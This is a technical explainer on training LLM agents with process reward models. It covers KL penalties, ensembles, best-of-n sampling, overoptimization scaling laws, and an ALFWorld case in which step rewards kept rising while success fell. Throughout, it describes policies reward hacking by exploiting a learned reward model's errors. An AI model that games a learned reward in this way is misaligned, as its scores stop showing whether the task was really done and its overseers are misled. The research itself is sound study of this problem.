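# KL penalties, ensembles, reward clipping and early stopping when agents are trained on learned step rewards

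## Learned step rewards and how a policy comes to exploit them

A language model works as an agent when it carries out a task by interacting repeatedly with an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a simulated house. Developers can train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high ones. A single reward at the end of a long attempt gives little information about which actions helped. One remedy is a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores every step. But the PRM is also trained on limited data, and an agent that optimizes the PRM's scores for long enough may raise them without getting better at the task. Much of the experimental evidence on limiting this problem comes from chat assistants, whose reward models give one score to each finished answer.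 It is much less settled how far that evidence holds for agents scored at every step.

### The agent loop

ALFWorld is a text-based game in which an agent does chores in a simulated house. A typical task, from Choudhury's *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), is "heat mug and put it in cabinet." The agent first reads an observation, here a description of the kitchen, then writes a few lines of reasoning and a command, such as "go to shelf 1". The environment returns a new observation (what is on the shelf), and the loop repeats until the hot mug is in a cabinet or the agent has used up its 30 turns. Choudhury's agents, small models with three billion parameters, averaged 12 to 15 actions per task.

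Each turn of this loop is one *step*, and the whole attempt is a *trajectory*. In mathematics, where most work on PRMs began, a step is one piece of reasoning in a written solution, and there is no environment to return observations. The *policy* is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution over the next action given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The *outcome reward* is given once, at the end, and is 1 if the hot mug is in the cabinet and 0 if not. If the agent searches two empty shelves, finds the mug, heats it, and then leaves it on the table, it gets 0 for the entire trajectory, including the steps it did well.

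### What a process reward model estimates

A PRM gives each step a number, but PRMs differ in what the number means, the most intuitive meaning being correctness. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a language model to predict the label at the end of each step. The labels stop at the first wrong step because, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), it is unclear what a "correct" continuation would be after an error. When the first error is at step $j$, training therefore raises the probability that the PRM assigns to "steps 1 to $j-1$ are correct and step $j$ is not".

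This does not transfer easily to the mug task. Looking on shelf 1 and finding nothing is not a mistake, even though it doesn't bring the mug any closer to the microwave. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *AgentPRM* about web agents, which can click the wrong button and go back. An agent that has to post a comment may even need to leave the right page to log in.

For agents, then, a more natural quantity is the chance of eventual success. Reinforcement learning calls this a Q-value:

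$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(\tau)\mid s_t,a_t\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R(\tau)$ the outcome reward of the trajectory $\tau$, and the expectation is over the ways policy $\pi$ might finish the task from there. Labels for such a PRM need no human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took a partial solution, let a language model complete it eight times, and checked the final answers. If six of the eight are right, the "soft" label is 0.75, and the "hard" label is 1 because at least one completion succeeded. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that hard labels overestimate the Q-value, while soft labels tend to underestimate it on difficult problems, where the model rarely finds the right answer. The method also takes a lot of compute, since ten steps with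 eight completions each require 80 trajectories for a single problem.

Choudhury's version for agents runs the policy on the same task many times and groups attempts that share a history and an action. If the agent picked up mug 2 after the same history in five attempts and three of them succeeded, the label is 0.6, ignoring any discount for later rewards. The PRM then learns to predict these averages. Xi and colleagues need fewer attempts because they build each label partly from the PRM's own estimates at neighbouring steps, corrected by the final outcome. They also train the PRM on the *change* in Q-value from one step to the next, so that it measures progress as well as the likelihood of eventual success. Their derivation assumes that an action has a determinate result, but when the agent does not know where the mug is, some of the measured progress from opening the right cupboard is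 due to luck.

A Q-value is defined for a particular policy. If the agent habitually leaves heated mugs on the table, heating the mug has a low Q-value, even if it is a sensible step. Once training removes the habit, the old label is wrong. Correctness labels do not have this problem, at least not in the same form.

The third kind of PRM is implicit. Nobody labels steps, and no model has an output dedicated to scoring them. Yuan and colleagues train a language model $\pi_\phi$ to tell right answers from wrong ones, with the restriction that its score must be a log-ratio of probabilities against a reference model. The score of a whole answer then splits into a sum of contributions, one per step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, carry the idea over to agents, where the reward for a step is

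$$r_t=c\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ a recent copy of the policy and $c$ a scaling constant. (The papers write $\beta$ for $c$, but $\beta$ has another job below.) For training they pair a successful trajectory $\tau^+$ with a failed one $\tau^-$ and minimize

$$-\log\sigma\left(c\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+)}-c\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^-)}\right)$$

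where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This pushes $\pi_\phi$ toward the actions of successful trajectories. If $\pi_\phi$ gives "heat mug 2" a probability of 0.3 where the old policy gave it 0.2, the log-ratio is about 0.41 and the step earns a positive reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to single actions, counts it as the main advantage that this approach needs no critic and no re-running of the environment. It does need a second language model, which Liu and colleagues update alongside the policy. And all of its information about steps comes from comparing whole trajectories, so a useless action that happens to be common in successful attempts will look good.

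### The objective with dense rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, give the objective for mathematical solutions. Rewritten for an agent, it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t+R(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x)}\right]$$

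Training adjusts $\theta$, the parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, to maximize $J$. The expectation averages over tasks $x$ from a training set $\mathcal{D}$ and over trajectories $\tau$ that the current policy produces on them. $T$ is the number of steps, $r_t$ is the step reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the step rewards against the outcome reward $R(\tau)$. The last term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before reinforcement learning, or a more recent copy. The log-ratio is positive when the trained policy makes the trajectory more likely than the reference policy does. The environment's replies have the same probability whichever policy is acting, so they cancel, and the log-ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its actions.

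Suppose a successful mug trajectory has 12 steps, an average step reward of 0.7, and a total log-ratio of 3, with $\alpha=0.1$. With $\beta=0.04$, the value Wang and colleagues used, the trajectory has a total reward of $0.84+1-0.12=1.72$. Even with a weight of one tenth, the step rewards contribute 0.84, almost as much as the 1 for success.

Actual methods often drop or change a term. Liu and colleagues train without the KL penalty. Choudhury has the policy maximize the Q-value of each action separately, instead of a sum over the trajectory. This makes sense because a Q-value already covers the rest of the task, so adding up the Q-values of twelve actions would count the same future success twelve times.

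### KL divergence in a two-action example

Averaged over the policy's own behaviour, the log-ratio in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single decision it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the agent is holding the cold mug and has two options, the microwave or the cabinet. The reference policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and the trained policy now chooses the microwave with probability 0.9. The divergence is

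$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53-0.16=0.37\text{ nats}$$

The KL divergence would be 0 if the two policies agreed and $\log 2\approx0.69$ if the trained policy always chose the microwave, so the penalty is fairly small for always taking an action that the reference policy already took half the time. If the reference policy had gone to the microwave only 1% of the time, raising that to 90% would give a divergence of about 3.8 nats, ten times as much as raising it from 50% to 90%. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on behaviour that was rare before training, whether it is a clever solution or a trick.

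### Three ways to train on these rewards

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional model, the value function, to predict how much reward the policy will collect from a given point. Actions that do better than predicted become more likely, and the others become less likely. PPO also clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities, which removes the incentive to make large changes to the policy in one training update. Unlike reward clipping, this does not limit the size of the reward.

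*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function. GRPO runs the policy several times on the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With step rewards, each token (a word or part of a word) gets credit for the normalized rewards of all the steps that follow it, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). The standard version puts the KL term directly in the training loss, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

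Online direct preference optimization (online DPO) uses only the PRM's ranking of responses, not the size of the gap between their scores. In Choudhury's experiments, the policy writes two responses to the same situation, the PRM scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring response more likely relative to the other, with the policy from the previous round as the reference.

### From reward-model error to overoptimization

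The *proxy reward* is the learned score that training optimizes, and the *true reward* is the success it is meant to represent. In the mug task, the proxy reward is the PRM's score and the true reward is a hot mug in the cabinet. Every PRM has errors, and many of them do little damage as long as the policy stays the same. Training makes them more damaging because it makes high-scoring actions more likely, including those scored high by mistake.

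Suppose the PRM overrates the pointless action "examine mug 2" by 0.6, and the reference policy takes that action in one step out of a hundred. Averaged over the reference policy's steps, the error is 0.006, which nobody would notice. If training raises the frequency of the action to one step in two, the average error rises to 0.3. The PRM has not changed, and it would still score very well in a test on the old trajectories.

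*Overoptimization* is the regime in which further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so true performance rises and then falls over the course of training. Many papers call the exploitation behind it "reward hacking". Choudhury names two causes: the policy drifts too far from the behaviour the PRM was trained on, or the PRM was trained on too few trajectories to generalize well. The two compound each other, because a PRM trained on little data becomes inaccurate after a smaller drift.

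For the same reason, a PRM that is good at choosing among answers may be a bad training target. Lightman and colleagues tested theirs by having it pick the best of many solutions from a fixed model, and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues trained policies with reward models that were strong at selection, some of the models failed to help and some made the policy worse, with policies collecting rewards for steps that contributed nothing. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, finds across the literature that PRMs often beat outcome-level models at selection, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where reward hacking may be severe. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this to the PRM being a learned judge, which a policy can game. A programmed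 check of the final result is meant to avoid this problem, but while a program can check whether the mug is in the cabinet, it is much harder to write one that checks whether looking on shelf 1 was a good idea.

*Conservative optimization* is training that deliberately limits how far a policy can follow a learned reward where that reward may be wrong. The KL penalty adds a term to the objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. In an ensemble, several reward models score the same step, and an uncertainty penalty lowers the reward estimate when their scores differ. Reward clipping caps the reward for any one step. Held-out checkpoint selection controls the length of training by keeping the saved version of the policy that does best on tasks outside the training set.

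## What experiments with chat reward models found

Measuring overoptimization in a chat assistant requires people to judge the policy's answers at many points during training, and each point takes many judgments because the differences between points are small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Their curves, together with later work that repeats or corrects them, are still the natural starting point for asking how far a policy can be optimized against a learned reward before true performance falls.

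### A gold reward model in place of human judges

The stand-in, or "gold" reward model, has six billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that used human preferences to train language models to follow instructions. The researchers defined its score as the true reward. For each comparison, the policy wrote two answers to a prompt, and the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, rescaled so that the initial policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

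The experiments used two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. Only one set of PPO runs included a KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ sampling does not train the policy. Instead, the policy generates $n$ answers, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy score.

One test prompt was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n=10$ and a small proxy, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With $n=100$, the winner was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. At $n=30{,}000$, an answer about potholes won, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Scores on single prompts vary like this, and a smooth rise and fall only appears in the average over many prompts.

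### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling defines a new distribution over answers, so it has a KL divergence from the original policy. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1 as $n$ grows. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gets the divergence from one integral:

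$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

At $n=16$ this is $2.7726-0.9375\approx1.84$ nats. It grows slowly from there, to 5.9 nats at $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats at $n=60{,}000$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, the divergence can never exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, however large $n$ is. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the $n$ samples are unlikely to contain duplicates. That assumption is reasonable for a paragraph of text but poor for an agent choosing between the microwave and the cabinet, if the divergence is measured over the command alone.

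### The two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the gold reward against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, since KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The constants with subscripts come from fitting the data and have nothing to do with the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the training objective.

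To find the peak of the best-of-$n$ curve, set its derivative $\alpha_{\text{bon}}-2\beta_{\text{bon}}d$ to zero. This gives

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

(A caption in the paper's appendix gives $\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Take $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}}=0.25$, which are invented values. The peak is then at $d=2$, or 4 nats:

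| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples already give 90% of the possible gain.

For reinforcement learning the derivative is $\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d-\beta_{\text{RL}}$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1},\qquad R^*=\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*$$

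With the values $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=0.45$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.15$, which are also invented, the gold reward peaks at 1.11, where $d=e^2\approx7.4$ and the divergence is about 55 nats. By 109 nats it has fallen only to 1.02, and it returns to zero at about 400 nats.

The best-of-$n$ formula passed a fair test. The researchers chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they later sampled up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot be right near the start of training, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. Neither formula described the proxy reward well.

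They also suggest why the true reward peaks and then falls. Suppose that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of the apparent gain from selecting answers with high proxy reward is then real, and half is due to noise. The proxy overstates the gain, but the true reward still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall. They suspect that the fall comes mainly from how the proxy scores answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every training comparison, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

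### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were more robust. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ stayed the same across reward-model sizes, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ shrank smoothly as the models grew. Because the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}$, a small change in $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ shifts the peak substantially. In the example above, lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises its height from 1.11 to 1.88.

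More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and above that all of them improved with more data. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons clearly improved the models. Larger models did not need much less data to cross the threshold, but other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this finding, so the researchers say the threshold may be peculiar to their setup.

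Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This is surprising, because one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

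### What the KL penalty changed

In one set of runs, the researchers varied the KL penalty, with the policy and proxy reward model both at 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL divergence, the runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward but not a measurably higher gold reward. The gold rewards of all the runs fell on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence.

This makes the penalty act much like early stopping. Without a penalty, the divergence keeps growing during training, and the gold reward follows the curve up to its peak and then down. With a penalty, the divergence levels off once the added penalty for drifting further outweighs what the policy can still gain from the proxy, which leaves the policy at some point on the same curve. In the invented example, a penalty that holds the policy at 30 nats gives a gold reward of 1.07, the same as a run without a penalty has when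 it passes 30 nats. A weaker penalty that lets the policy settle at 200 nats, well past the peak, gives 0.74. Setting the coefficient is therefore another way of deciding when to stop, and doing it well requires some measurement of the true reward.

The extra proxy reward gained with the KL penalty is no advantage here, because it only widens the gap between the proxy's score and the gold model's score. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other runs.

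They were cautious about this result because they had seen some evidence that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO also limits large training updates, which slows the drift from the initial policy. This indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they say they do not know why.

There is some evidence that the form of the penalty matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed penalty, a penalty that weakens from round to round, and "reference resets", in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference policy. The weakening penalty beat the fixed one, and resets beat both, even though resets and the weakening penalty have the same optimal policy in each round if the earlier rounds converged.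 This difference would be hard to explain if a penalty only chose a stopping point on a fixed curve. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near a region where the reward model has proved reliable. So the 2022 result is best read as a finding about a penalty toward one fixed reference policy, under one set of PPO settings.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as DPO, train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize, even though they have no proxy to query during training. They used three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of the KL constraint to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used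 GPT-4 to judge the summaries against those in the dataset.

The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, whereas the largest showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

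The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ form, fitted about equally well, so I would not read much into the difference between the two formulas. In both papers, the curve rises and then falls.

The cause may be different, though. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for $y_1$ over $y_2$ and one for $y_2$ over $y_1$. The DPO loss only requires the policy to treat $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally. A policy can do this by splitting its probability between them, or by putting nearly all of it on $y_3$, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny part of the space of possible answers, so the loss permits many policies that favor unjudged answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues' implicit step rewards for agents come from a similar loss on pairs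 of trajectories, although their method keeps collecting trajectories from the current policy, which should reduce the problem.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that, within a given model size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs did not predict the quality of the policy.

### Later replications with reward models

The rise and fall also appears in open models with separate reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a policy of 410 million. They took the setup largely from Coste and colleagues' work on ensembles. In the first round of training, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. They then collected new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrained the proxy on all the data so far, and restarted training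 from the original policy. After four rounds the gold reward no longer collapsed, but a small amount of overoptimization remained, and most methods improved little after the third round. Restarting mattered because policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair by further training.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports the same pattern with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and a much smaller proxy. With a smaller dataset, the proxy was less accurate and the decline under PPO began earlier, as expected from the 2022 results.

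Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-$n$ sampling and similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Their abstract calls a rise followed by a fall "inevitable", which is stronger than the theorem, because the true reward may also keep rising as $n$ grows, fall from the start, or fall first and rise later. This result rules out a curve with several peaks, so anyone who can measure the true reward can search for the best $n$ fairly easily. The theorem does not cover PPO.

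### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton never found a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL budget in nats, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, where true rewards are normally distributed, the gain $\Delta$ over the reference policy satisfies

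$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two parts of the minimum are separate limits. A policy that may drift by only $K$ nats can't select very strongly among answers, however good its information about them is. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so the data provide no evidence for preferring any answer outside that set. The best of $2M$ random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of $\log M$. The useful KL budget therefore grows with $\log M$, so a dataset 500 times as large justifies only about $\log 500\approx6.2$ additional nats.

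To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The pattern held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

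This fills the gap that the 2022 paper left, with some qualifications. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the same proxy, so the evidence for the exact form comes mostly from the larger proxies, where the difference was statistically significant. The researchers enlarged the dataset from 2 prompts to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each prompt, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The bound gives an upper limit on the gain and does not predict how far the true reward falls with too much optimization.

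Most importantly, they did not train any policies. They used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of the same samples that imitates KL-penalized training. Applied to PPO, the rule would allow about $\log 1{,}000\approx7$ nats for a thousand comparisons, yet Wolf and colleagues, with about that much data in their first round, saw a collapse only beyond 200 nats. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling to get the same improvement, so a limit in nats for one is a poor guide to the limit for the other.

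### Five assumptions behind these results

At least one agent trained on step rewards has shown the same rise and fall, so the basic problem also occurs outside chat. Whether the more specific findings apply to such agents depends on five features of the chat experiments.

1. The reward model gives one score to each finished answer. An agent scored at every step may be able to collect for the same overrated action several times in one trajectory.

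2. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did estimate what replacing it would do: splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, should add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. But this assumes that the fitted constants stay the same from round to round. For agents, freezing also leaves a PRM trained on Q-values out of date.

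3. The prompts come from a fixed distribution. Nothing a chat policy writes in these experiments affects which prompt comes next. An agent's actions determine most of what it observes afterwards, so training changes the situations that the PRM has to score as well as the actions.

4. A gold model takes the place of real success. The 2022 paper acknowledges that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and that errors shared by the gold and proxy models may make the results unrepresentative. Agents are easier to study in this respect, at least when a program can check whether the mug is in the cabinet.

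5. KL divergence measures the amount of optimization. Within one method it gave clean curves, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against comparing methods by it. A policy can change in ways that have no effect on either reward and still use up many nats, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially for very few.

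## A case where step rewards kept rising while an agent got worse

Choudhury's ALFWorld study of February 2025 gives a clear example of overoptimization in an agent. It plotted both the PRM's scores and the agent's success rate over training. The study calls its method AgentPRM, a name Xi and colleagues also used for a different method they published in November 2025.

### Three stages in each iteration

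Training runs in iterations of three stages. First, the current policy plays the training games several times each to produce the success-rate labels, written $\hat{Q}$ here. Second, a PRM $Q_\phi$ learns to predict the labels by minimizing

$$-\hat{Q}\log Q_\phi(s,a)-(1-\hat{Q})\log\left(1-Q_\phi(s,a)\right)$$

For a label of 0.6, this loss is smallest when the PRM's output is also 0.6. Third, online DPO trains a new policy $\pi_i$ to maximize

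$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S},\;a\sim\pi_i}\left[Q_\phi(s,a)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{i-1})$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is a stored set of histories. The PRM learned from the trajectories of the reference policy $\pi_{i-1}$, so its scores should be most reliable for similar behaviour. The new policy then plays the games to produce data for the next PRM, and also becomes the next reference policy.

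In the third stage, the policy trains on stored histories instead of playing the game. It proposes actions for one history, the PRM ranks them, and training moves on to another. Within an iteration, this closely resembles training a chat assistant on a fixed set of prompts with one score per response. The policy can't be rewarded for the same overrated action several times in one trajectory, because no trajectory is being scored. Its choices affect later observations only when it plays whole games, either in a test or to collect data for the next PRM.

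### Success over three iterations

The policy and the PRM were both versions of Llama 3.2. The initial policy had learned by imitating example trajectories. There were 3,257 training games in six categories, and the policy played 10,000 trajectories in each iteration. The test used 134 games from outside the training distribution. (The paper's tables say 136, but only 134 fits the percentages.)

| Policy | Success | Success with best-of-16 | Average actions |
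|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.9% | 67.9% | 14.9 |
| Iteration 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14.0 |
| Iteration 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 12.6 |
| Iteration 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 12.7 |

In the best-of-16 column, the policy proposes 16 actions each turn and the PRM picks one. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that was prompted but not trained for the game, succeeded in 76.1% of the games. The final gain, from 85.8% to 88.1%, is a difference of three games.

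Within each iteration, success rose and then levelled off. Choudhury attributes this to the policy exploiting the PRM outside its training distribution, but the paper's other results suggest a different cause for the first iteration. When the PRM that had just trained the policy chose among 16 of the policy's proposals, success rose from 73.9% to 84.3%. If the policy had already been exploiting that PRM's errors, selecting even more strongly for high PRM scores should not have helped this much.

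Two further runs with the same PRM and initial policy also did better. One took half of its stored histories from an expert's trajectories and reached 82%. The other used a training prompt that included an instruction to try different strategies, and reached 84%. The first PRM could evidently have improved the policy further, so the policy probably levelled off because it rarely proposed better actions.

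### The run in which success fell

The evidence for overoptimization is stronger in another run, which used a PRM trained on 10,000 trajectories. After the first 400 training updates, the success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's score on validation data kept rising. Choudhury also tried an ensemble of PRMs trained on different parts of the data, but all of their scores rose during training, so the ensemble didn't help detect the decline.

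If the success rate came from the same 134 games, the fall amounts to about 16 games. That is more than chance would usually produce, but it comes from one run, and the paper doesn't identify which iteration that run belongs to. The runs in the table stopped at about 400 updates, near the point where this run began to decline, which may be why they show a plateau and no fall.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much data the main runs used. Its description of the setup gives 10,000 trajectories per iteration, but a later comparison lists 70,000 for the same 73.9% policy. If the larger number is right, the PRM in the run that declined was trained on much less data than those in the main runs, so the runs differed in data as well as length.

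The decline happened even with a KL penalty in the objective, so including one is not enough by itself to prevent it. It is unclear how much the penalty helped, because the paper reports neither a run without it nor the KL divergence that the policy reached, and leaves the value of $\beta$ to the accompanying code. The penalty may have delayed the decline, and a larger $\beta$ might have prevented it, perhaps while reducing some of the earlier gains. Choudhury describes the experiment as controlling for drift to study the effect of too little data, but without those measurements it is hard to separate the two.

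### Why more trajectories and a new PRM help

Ten thousand trajectories spread evenly over 3,257 games come to about three attempts per game. If an action leads to success 60% of the time, an average over three attempts has a standard error of 0.28. Seventy thousand trajectories give about 21 attempts per game, which reduces the standard error to 0.11 for an action that all of them share.

Most actions appear in far fewer attempts than that, because two attempts at the same game soon diverge. If an action occurs in only one attempt, its label depends entirely on how that attempt ended. For example, if the agent examined the mug for no reason and then happened to complete the task, "examine mug 2" gets a high label. The PRM can average out some of this noise by learning from similar situations in other games, and training on more trajectories provides more of these situations.

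Another of Choudhury's comparisons, in which a PRM learned to rank two actions taken from the same history, also shows how thin the coverage is. Ranking is closer to how online DPO uses a PRM, but with 70,000 trajectories it worked about as well as predicting Q-values, not better. Choudhury suggests that this is because far fewer histories occurred more than once, so the ranking version had much less data to learn from. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest in their survey that having too few step-level annotations may cause the noisy signals and reward hacking of PRMs in reinforcement learning.

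Retraining the PRM helps in a different way, because the new data come from the policy that has been exploiting the old PRM. Suppose training has made "examine mug 2" common. The next 10,000 trajectories will contain thousands of examples of it, including many in which the agent ran out of turns, so the action's label falls. Retraining also updates the Q-values to match the current policy.

Training the PRM on more successful trajectories may also help. In the second iteration, most of the improvement came within the first 150 updates, earlier than in the first. Choudhury takes this as a sign that the second PRM, which had more successes to learn from, gave better guidance. Success still levelled off in the third iteration, which Choudhury attributes to the limited capacity of a small model.

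### Blending in a reference policy's estimates

A further experiment tested how to train an agent with only 10,000 trajectories and an existing policy that succeeds 65% of the time. In the first attempt, the agent learned to imitate that policy and was then trained on the PRM as usual. Its success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before rising again. This problem differs from the late decline described above because the agent lost much of what it had learned by imitation early in PRM training. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the PRM.

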